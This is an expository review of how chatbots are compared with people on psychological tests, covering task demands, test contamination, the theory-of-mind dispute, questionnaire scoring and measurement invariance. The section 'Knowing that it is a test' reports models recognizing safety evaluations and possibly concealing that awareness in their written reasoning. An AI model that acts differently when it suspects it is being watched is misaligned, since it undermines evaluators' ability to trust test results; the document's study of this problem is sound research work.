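### How extra demands lower a model's score

A task demand makes a test harder without being part of the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an arithmetic problem written as a story requires reading as well as arithmetic. Hu and Frank (2024) predicted in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that such demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

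Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them further trained as chatbots. On two reasoning tests, they compared writing out an answer with choosing from a list. On word prediction and grammar, they compared answering a question about language with the probabilities the model gave to the words themselves. The less demanding methods, choosing from a list and measuring probabilities, generally produced better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The relationship between the gap and model size was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, its abilities also showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

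Guessing may explain part of the result for the reasoning tests. Suppose a weak model can solve 10 percent of the problems and a strong one 90 percent. If they have to write out the answer, they score 10 and 90. If they choose between two options and guess on the problems they can't solve, they score 55 and 95 on average. The difference between the two methods is 45 points for the weak model and 5 for the strong one, even if writing out the answer makes the problems no harder for either. Guessing doesn't explain the results for word prediction, which Hu and Frank measured by the probability of the right word, or for grammar, where both methods had a chance level of 50 percent. The evidence was strong for word prediction but only just significant for grammar ($p = 0.046$).

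We also can't assume that a task that is easy for people is easy for a model. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat people at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people could look back at the shuffled alphabet while they worked. Researchers can test the counting explanation by letting the models run code, but this gives the models a tool that people didn't have.

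### Time limits and viewing conditions

Researchers often say little about how they tested people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human results, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

To find out how much such details matter, the researchers gave people 960 questions from ten of these tests. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover 192 questions that the researchers also gave to other participants with the original answer options (up to five).

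| Viewing condition | All questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | Same questions, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question afterwards | 66.9 | 59.2 | 41.1 |
| 80 ms, question first | 68.7 | 62.3 | 41.5 |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8 | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0 | 73.6 | 57.8 |

Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition, but only six in the last. A claim that models outperform people could therefore depend on how long the people had to look. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how researchers test models.

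Even that condition doesn't show the most that people can do. On a test of finding small details in large images, people scored 60.6 percent, whereas the test's creators had reported 98.95 percent. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer formats, but participants in the new study also couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see on their screens. The models' mistakes were spread over many kinds of question, while people's were concentrated in tests with fine detail. That difference is a good reason to follow Ivanova's third rule and compare errors as well as scores.

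### Attention, exclusions and the choice of people

People get tired and bored. The Italian students made some mistakes even on easy sentences, which the researchers attributed to lapses of attention. A chatbot doesn't tire over a 45-minute session, although a long context can change its answers in other ways.

Online studies often include attention checks, questions that anyone who is reading carefully will get right. Kang and colleagues kept only people who failed at most two of eight. Such exclusions affect the comparison. If attentive people score 90 percent on a test with two options, and a tenth of the sample clicks at random, the average is

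$$0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 50 = 86$$

Removing participants who clicked at random raises the human score by four points. Excluding them is reasonable if the researcher wants to know what people can do, but less so if the question is how a chatbot compares with the workers it might replace. Discarding a chatbot's unusable replies raises the same issue, because it also removes failures. In either case, researchers should decide what to exclude before anyone sees the scores.

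The comparison also depends on which people take the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a review by Wei and colleagues that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and human scores with no estimate of uncertainty. Psychology students who take part for course credit, as in the Italian experiment, are a convenience sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Such a sample would suit a claim about educated adults in general, but a claim that a chatbot matches therapists requires a sample of therapists.

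Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Psychologists who test chatbots could report the same details.

### Spoken and visual tests turned into text

An examiner normally reads the verbal questions of an intelligence test aloud, and the person has to remember them. A chatbot that gets the questions as text can refer back to every word. But it can't hear a sarcastic tone or see a worried face, so the experimenter has to leave such cues out or describe them. A description like "she said sarcastically" may give away the answer.

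Changing the medium can also affect people and models differently. Lappin describes experiments in which people rated how natural a sentence sounded. When they read a passage of text first, they rated bad sentences a little higher and good ones a little lower. Looking at an image first had almost no such effect on people, but it did on models that could process images. Jang and colleagues, who ran the image experiment, suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when judging a sentence, while a model keeps it as part of the context.

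### Reasoning before answering

Someone who fails to solve a math problem in their head may succeed with pen and paper, and prompting a language model to work step by step can help it in a similar way. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that standard language models can't solve many multi-step problems if they must answer immediately, and experiments in which the same model solved more problems when it could reason at greater length.

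In one example, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model could repeat its internal computation before answering. It at first favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, but switched to "glow sticks" with more repetitions, so its first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't understand the sentence.

It isn't clear how much reasoning by a chatbot corresponds to a minute of human thought. If the instructions ask people for the first answer that comes to mind, a chatbot that reasons for several pages is taking a different test. But a ban on reasoning may hold back the chatbot more than a time limit holds back people. An experimenter can test people both when they answer quickly and when they take their time, and test the chatbot at both low and high reasoning settings. If the chatbot does better than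 people only when it reasons at length and they have to hurry, the report should make that clear.

### Bias in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers can give a model too much credit by treating a good score as proof of a human ability, but they also describe two ways of giving it too little. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, as with GPT-2 and the nested sentences. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can really add, even if the procedure is unlike anything people do, whereas a model that has only memorized a huge table of sums can't.

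A critic might reply that human thinking must be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they would use those abilities to decide what to look for, without requiring a model to match them in every respect.

Researchers may also overestimate people, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics are far more skeptical of machines' scores than of the human performance they compare them with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says this could mean expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model in grammar tests while ignoring people's mistakes.

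Someone determined to defend a model could misuse the distinction between performance and competence by blaming every failure on the test conditions. That explanation is useful only if it leads to a test. Lampinen's explanation implied that examples would improve the model's score, and they did. Sometimes the test conditions don't seem to explain the difference between people and machines. Firestone describes nine image-recognition programs that learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and programs had the same two possible answers, and blurry vision could not account for the programs' failure, so Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep.

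## Tests the chatbot has already seen

Even when people and a chatbot take a test under the same conditions, the chatbot may have an advantage because it may have been trained on the answers. Most people who take a false-belief test know little about such tests, but psychologists have published them since the 1980s, along with the correct answers and extensive discussion. Much of that text is probably in the models' training data.

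A model may have memorized a particular item and its answer, or it may have learned only a pattern, such as "the character looks where she left the object", and apply it to a story it has never seen. Changing the names and objects guards against memorized items but not learned patterns. Starting a new chat or banning references doesn't help with either, because the trained model stays the same.

A researcher who has new items as hard as the published ones can estimate roughly how much recall contributes. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $m$ of the published items and works out a share $s$ of the rest. It scores $s$ on the new items, and on the published ones it scores

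$$m + (1 - m)s$$

If the model scores 0.60 on the new items and 0.90 on the published ones, then $m$ is $(0.90 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.75$, so the model would be recalling three quarters of the published answers. This estimate is too high if the new items are harder for reasons other than being unfamiliar, and too low if the model can apply a remembered pattern to the new items. Researchers have argued about both possibilities for years.

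### The false-belief dispute

Kosinski (2023) posted the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* in February 2023. It used new stories, written in August 2021 by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. The models' training data came from before September 2021. Kosinski also reset the model after every answer.

In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. The model had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3.5 called davinci-003, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. It also predicted that Sam would find popcorn if she opened the bag. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model predicted that John would look in the basket.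 Kosinski concluded that such models did about as well as nine-year-olds.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two theory-of-mind stories so that the usual answer was no longer correct, but GPT-3.5 still gave that answer.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95 |
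| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98 |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94 |
| The cat is on top of the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97 |
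| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99 |

These figures suggest that GPT-3.5 was following the usual pattern, because a merely confused model would have divided its probability more evenly between the two answers. The last change is the most convincing, since it adds no new objects or concepts and Mark obviously knows what he did with the cat. The version in which Sam can't read is weaker. She can't see into the bag either, so she has no reason to believe that it holds popcorn or chocolate, and there is no good way to complete the sentence.

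The answers also depended on details Ullman had not meant to test. When the sentence about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn", by 58 percent to 36. Ullman at first reported the opposite, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". This is more evidence that the model was unreliable, but it also means one completion of one altered story shouldn't count for much.

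Ullman thinks a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but completely fails on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it has learned 99 percent of multiplication, because it probably memorized the small ones. Ullman also rejects the choice Kosinski offered between accepting that models have theory of mind and doubting the tests psychologists use on people. Ullman argues that when we judge whether someone understands, we can consider how they are probably producing their answers, so a test that is good evidence about a child can be poor evidence about a program.

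Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six sets of social reasoning tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. One set combined Kosinski's 40 stories with versions involving true beliefs and versions based on Ullman's changes. Davinci-003 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 75 percent, but they got every question right for only 61 and 57 percent of the stories. Both models did better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 32 and 25 percent.

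The gap was larger on another set of stories about moved objects, some of which left out or repeated information. GPT-4 and davinci-003 had both scored 87 percent on Kosinski's stories of this kind. On the new set, they scored 52 and 21 percent, even without the questions about what one character thinks another believes. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability but relied on shallow shortcuts. They also noticed that models did better on older datasets. Models had had longer to learn from those datasets, but researchers had also deliberately made the newer ones harder, so the higher scores on older datasets don't by themselves show contamination.

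### One story in several versions

Kosinski revised the study later in 2023, and the journal *PNAS* published it in 2024. The revised study had 40 tasks with eight versions each. One version contained a false belief, three were controls in which the character's belief was true, and the other four repeated these with the two contents or locations swapped. A model had to complete two sentences per version, one about the facts and one about the belief, and it solved a task only if it got all 16 right.

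The table shows the results that different ways of answering would produce in the popcorn story. The last column covers Ullman's transparent bag, which was not among Kosinski's controls.

| How the model answers | Original story | Sam looks inside | Label says "popcorn" | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the label | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate |
| Names the real contents | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn |
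| Assumes that Sam is wrong | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Works out what Sam knows | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn |
| Works out what Sam knows, but misunderstands "transparent" | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate |

Four of the five ways give the right answer to the original story, so a correct answer there is little evidence of how the model reached it. The two controls in the middle rule out the cruder shortcuts. Swapping popcorn and chocolate also detects a model that is biased toward one of the words. A model could still produce the right pattern by combining several shortcuts, though this becomes less likely as more versions are added.

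GPT-4 got all of Kosinski's versions of this story right. In 1,000 completions at a temperature of 1, it chose "popcorn" 88.5 percent of the time after Sam had looked inside, and at least 99.6 percent when the label was correct or a cousin had told her about the popcorn. It solved 75 percent of the 40 tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. It did better on mislabeled containers (90 percent) than on moved objects (60 percent).

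Davinci-003 did much worse than it had in the first version of the study. Its score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 percent when the true-belief controls were added. The scoring exaggerates such differences. If a model gets each sentence right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it solves a task with probability

$$p^{16}$$

A score of 75 percent then requires getting about 98 percent of the sentences right, and a score of 20 percent requires about 90 percent. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder stories, so the true sentence accuracy may be lower. The comparison with six-year-olds is also loose, since children's answers are usually scored more leniently.

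In reply to Ullman, Kosinski objected that eight altered stories based on two tasks can't show how often a model fails. A model may also fail for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may similarly have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

The complaint about numbers is fair, but Kosinski's own controls showed that davinci-003 failed often, as Ullman had suspected. Transparency also can't explain why the model got Mark's belief wrong. Kosinski's evidence is much stronger for GPT-4, which Ullman had not tested.

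In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out what models were missing. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications corrects many of the errors on Ullman's stories. But a story that spells out what Sam can see gives the model part of the reasoning needed to work out what she believes, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have done that part alone.

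*Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a critical letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues published in *PNAS* in July 2025, suggests that developers may have trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, given the sudden jump in their scores. A model trained this way should find false beliefs where there are none, for instance when the container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. The letter also calls for tasks with "radically different patterns" from those in the literature, because a model that had learned the pattern would still pass if only the characters and objects were new.

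Kosinski's paper already gave a partial answer. Training data inevitably includes stories about people with false beliefs, but children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories. Kosinski argued that adapting a remembered solution to the controls would itself require something like theory of mind. Pang and colleagues think pattern recognition might be enough. To settle this, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how different a new task must be from familiar ones. Otherwise critics can attribute any success to a more general pattern, while defenders attribute any failure to something unrelated to beliefs.

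### Altered stories and newer models

Ullman's stories are now public too, so models may have learned them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on seven of his eight changes. They tested models that reason at length before answering, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned two points. A nearly correct answer, or a mistake that the model later corrected, earned one point. The table gives the average percentage of possible points, calculated from their results for each story.

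| Model | Mislabeled containers, four changes | Moved object in plain sight, two changes | Character told about the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok 3 mini | 88 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 81 | 25 | 100 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 69 | 0 | 75 |

All five models had perfect scores on the standard first-order version of the Sally–Anne test, where a character looks for an object that someone has moved, so that test can no longer distinguish between them. Their scores still differ on the altered stories, and the reasoning models did much better on most of those than GPT-3.5 had.

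Nearly all the models failed when the moved object was in plain sight. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Misunderstanding transparency is a poor explanation for this failure, since the models had done well on the stories about transparent bags and the flower was out in the open.

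De Haan and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' inability to picture the scene. They doubt that the models failed because they recognized the classic test, since recognition alone wouldn't explain why they had improved on so many other tasks. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model may reason well in general and still fall back on a known answer when a story looks familiar. Researchers could test this by rewriting the flower story so that it doesn't resemble the Sally–Anne test but still requires the same picture of the room.

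The right answers to the stories are also somewhat debatable. Adu might walk straight to the chest out of habit before noticing the suitcase, and without answers from people, we can't tell how many would choose the chest. There were only two stories for each change, and companies have since released newer models that may pass them.

With reasoning turned off, Claude sometimes corrected itself when questioned. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude replied that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes and called this a classic example. When asked only "Why?", it reconsidered and said Jake would remember the toys. Claude could evidently work out the answer but didn't at first.

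Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observe in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the growing number of tests has not brought researchers closer to agreement.

### What models know about questionnaires

A model may have learned a personality questionnaire's statements, the trait each one measures and which answers raise the score, even though the questionnaire has no correct answers to memorize. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this knowledge with four widely used questionnaires about personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

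Researchers first gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's text. The models' answers averaged 0.31 on a computed measure of similarity in meaning to the original items. A plain definition of the trait each item measures would have scored 0.32, so the average model showed no sign of remembering the items. GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is much better evidence of recall.

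The researchers then removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". The models restored the exact word 39 percent of the time on average, with GPT-5 at 79 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64 percent.

Models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at matching items to traits. Han and colleagues count this as contamination, but a person who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that a statement about worrying belongs to neuroticism. The high score may mean only that the models understand English. Newly written items would have been a useful control. If GPT-5 could restore the missing word in new items just as often, even its 79 percent success rate on the published items would not show that it remembered them.

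In the last test, the researchers gave each model an item and a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it. The targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores. On a five-point scale, random answers would miss by an average of

$$\frac{2 + 1.2 + 2}{3} \approx 1.73$$

points. Averaged over the four questionnaires, two of which may use longer scales, GPT-5 missed by only 0.10. GPT-4o missed by 0.77, although it made few mistakes when asked how the answers are scored, so knowing the scoring rules is not the same as being able to use them.

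These results show that newer models can produce almost any profile on request, but not that they do so without being asked. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model not knowing how a questionnaire works.

### New items, new structures and secret keys

The most common remedy is to write new items. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote a new set by hand to test chains of mental states such as "I think that you believe that she knows", and collected new answers from adults for comparison. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and did better than adults on the chains with six levels. A model trained before the items were written can't have memorized them, but a later model could if its training data includes them.

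Changing a test's structure also helps keep a chatbot from relying on remembered patterns. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states lead to behavior, and test for such a model instead of adding another version of a standard task. They think GPT-4o falls short despite its success on ordinary benchmarks. But the more a test differs from familiar ones, the less the existing evidence of validity applies to it, and a chatbot may fail because of some new demand in the test.

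The dispute about letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet shows how hard it is to avoid such demands. Webb and colleagues blamed the models' failures on the extra counting these puzzles require. In a 2025 reply, they reported that models could solve the altered puzzles when allowed to write and run code. A program can count letters, but the model still has to find the rule, so this result makes it less likely that the earlier successes were only recall.

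Translating the questionnaire is a weaker remedy, because a chatbot that can translate an item back into English may also recognize it. Han and colleagues tested only English items, so their results can't show whether this happens. Translation can also change the scores for reasons unrelated to contamination, as Xie and colleagues found with seven languages.

A secret answer key works best when the scoring isn't obvious from the questions. The study of twelve social situations used an unpublished key, so the chatbots could not have memorized which responses earned points. They could still have learned what sensible people recommend in such situations, but that knowledge is arguably part of what the test measures. A secret key would help little with a personality questionnaire, because GPT-5 can usually tell from a statement which answer raises the score. Secrecy also makes a study harder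 for others to check.

A researcher could combine these remedies by giving the same model the published items, close paraphrases and items with a new structure, after checking that people find all three about equally hard. Lower scores on the paraphrases than on the published items would suggest that the model remembered the wording. If scores fell only on the items with a new structure, that would suggest that the model remembered a pattern, or that it finds the new structure harder than people do.

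### Knowing that it is a test

A model can recognize a test without having memorized any of its items. A numbered list of statements to rate from 1 to 5 looks like a questionnaire even if all the statements are new. Conversely, a model might have memorized "I worry about things" from a personality inventory and still answer it as part of an ordinary conversation. Writing new items therefore doesn't prevent a model from behaving differently when a prompt looks like a test.

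Most of the recent evidence comes from safety tests, in which companies stage situations to see whether a model will misbehave. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to its evaluators, "I think you're testing me". According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), similar behavior appeared in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially in strange situations. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but concluded that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

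Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had. It also wrote down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may have considered this more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

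*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding from November that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra was often aware of being tested without writing it down, and expects later versions always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes well beyond a comparison of two models. But if a model can notice a test without mentioning it, researchers can't conclude that a model was unaware just because its output doesn't mention being tested.

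Questionnaires are probably easier to recognize than these staged situations, which their designers try to make realistic. Recognition also matters more for questionnaires than for false-belief stories. A model that recognizes a false-belief test can do little except try to answer correctly, although it may settle on the classic answer too quickly. On a questionnaire, it can present itself in whatever way its training favors, and models have described themselves more flatteringly when they saw many items in one prompt. A low anxiety score, like a low rate of misbehavior in Apollo's tests, may therefore reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested.

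People also know when they are filling in a questionnaire, and many try to make a good impression, so human norms already include that effect. A chatbot's score would be comparable in this respect only if recognizing the test changed its answers by about as much, which nobody can assume. Models may also differ in how readily they recognize a test and how they respond when they do, so a ranking of chatbots by agreeableness could partly reflect those differences.

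An experimenter can measure the effect of recognition by asking for the same ratings with and without a statement that they belong to a personality test, as Salecha and colleagues did with GPT-4. If the answers change, recognition affects the score. If they don't, recognition may have no effect, or the model may have recognized the questionnaire both times. The second explanation is less likely if the experimenter sends each item in a separate chat, and even less likely if the item comes up in an ordinary conversation, such as when a user asks whether the chatbot ever worries about giving bad advice. But the reworded question is a new item, so researchers need separate evidence that it measures the same thing.

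## Whether a score means the same for a chatbot as for a person

Psychologists work out what an item measures partly by looking at how people's answers to it vary with their answers to other items. If people who agree with "I worry about things" also tend to agree with "I get stressed out easily" and disagree with "I keep my cool", the three items may reflect a single trait, and it makes sense to combine the answers into one score. A chatbot's answers may not follow this pattern. If they don't, researchers can still use the manual written for people to compute a score, but it is unclear what that score describes.

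### How a questionnaire is built

Most studies of chatbot personality use questionnaires for the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To build these questionnaires, psychologists collect answers to candidate items from a large sample of people. They then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between the items. They keep the items that correlate strongly with one factor and hardly at all with the others.

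For a single trait, the usual model is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, and $\xi$ is the test taker's level on the trait, which can't be observed directly. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, usually the average person. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

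Suppose we rescale the answers and the trait to have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in one item is unrelated to the noise in another. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Two items with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36. Psychologists work backward from such correlations to the loadings, so a loading describes differences between test takers. If everyone gave the same answers, the loadings could not be estimated. It is obvious that different people are different test takers, but researchers have to decide what counts as a different test taker when they study chatbots, and they have made different choices.

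### Measurement invariance

The position paper by Sühr and colleagues takes its formal definition of measurement invariance from Meredith (1993):

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

$F$ is the distribution of answers and $g$ is the group, either people or chatbots. The equation means that a person and a chatbot with the same trait level should have the same distribution of answers.

Psychologists also use weaker versions of this property. Metric invariance requires the two groups to have the same loadings. Scalar invariance also requires them to have the same intercepts.

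The difference matters when a researcher compares a chatbot with human norms. Suppose an item about worrying has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 in people, so someone one unit above average in neuroticism answers 3.5. In chatbots, the loading is also 0.5, but the intercept is 2 because developers have trained them to deny worrying. A chatbot at the same trait level answers 2.5. The researcher can still compare chatbots with one another, since half a point corresponds to one unit of the trait in both groups. But comparing the 2.5 with the human average of 3 would make the chatbot seem calmer than the average person, although its neuroticism is higher. If the loading differed too, the researcher would need a new scale even to compare chatbots with one another.

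The position paper gives an example of an item whose loadings differ between people and GPT-4. In a sample of 470 people, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness, another name for openness, and at most 0.22 on any other trait. When GPT-4 answered the same questionnaire in 100 runs at a temperature of 1, the item loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, about the same as on neuroticism (0.24). Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

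This comparison is rough. The researchers used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis and will produce five components from almost any data if set to extract five. They named each component after the trait whose items had the largest loadings on it. If GPT-4's answers had no open-mindedness component, the 0.25 is the item's loading on some other component that was given that name. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answer to each one never varied between runs. The example is still a reason to doubt that the human scoring applies to GPT-4, but we can't infer the item's true loading from it.

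### A human-looking score from a tendency to agree

A score can also look human when the answers have nothing to do with the trait. Take an extraversion scale with four ordinary items, such as "I am talkative", and four reverse-keyed ones, such as "I am quiet". A model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 to all eight. The scorer flips the reversed answers, so that each 4 becomes a 2, and the average is

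$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 4 \times 2}{8} = 3$$

A model that agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet scores at the midpoint of the scale, close to typical human averages, because the two answers cancel out. Its answers show only a tendency to agree.

Meyer and colleagues separate this tendency from the trait with two simple calculations. Let $R_f$ be the average answer to the ordinary items and $R_r$ the average answer to the reversed items before flipping. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the estimates are

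$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2} \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - 3$$

The table applies them to five invented test takers.

| Test taker | Ordinary items | Reversed items, before flipping | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Moderately extraverted person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Extravert | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
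| Extravert who tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The first three test takers all get a score of 3. Balanced scales at least prevent the bias from changing the average. The model that always answers 4 would score 3.5 on six ordinary items and two reversed ones, and 4 on eight ordinary items. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less extraverted by choosing different items.

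Across people, the averages for ordinary and reversed items should move in opposite directions. In the human sample that Meyer and colleagues used, the two averages for neuroticism correlated at −0.82. Across their 56 models, the correlation was +0.68. Models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. If $\rho$ is this correlation, the share of the variance between test takers that comes from bias is

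$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

This gives 9 percent for people and 84 percent for the models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in the models.

Some models leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, so a general eagerness to please users doesn't explain the bias well. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4 current in spring 2026, had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice that median for openness and extraversion.

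### Five traits that don't separate

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for both problems. The study appeared at an ACM conference in November 2025, but its models are from 2023.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave each model a 50-item questionnaire and compared its answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. To measure bias, they flipped the scores on the reversed items and subtracted their average from that of the ordinary items. The difference is about zero for someone with no bias and 2 for a model that always answers 4. It was as much as 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which was very rare in people ($p < 0.005$). For GPT-4 it was 0.6, larger than for 89 percent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

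The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire with 12 items for each trait. The researchers wanted to study how answers vary together, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. So the researchers used the system prompt to briefly describe a fictional person, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day, and told the model to answer accordingly. They collected 100 questionnaires per model with a new chat for every item and another 100 with all the items in one conversation. In a third version, they planted a different answer to the first item instead of using a description.

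In people's answers, items that measure the same trait group together, and reversed items have loadings with the opposite sign. None of the models showed this pattern in any version. GPT-4 came closest, separating some ordinary items from reversed ones. Llama 2's answers seemed to reflect only two components when the first answer was planted.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified beforehand fits the data. The table shows Cronbach's alpha and the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Psychologists conventionally accept an index of at least 0.95. The models' figures are from the version with descriptions and all items in one conversation.

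| Test taker | Alpha | Fit: one factor per trait | Fit: three subscales per trait | Fit: all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

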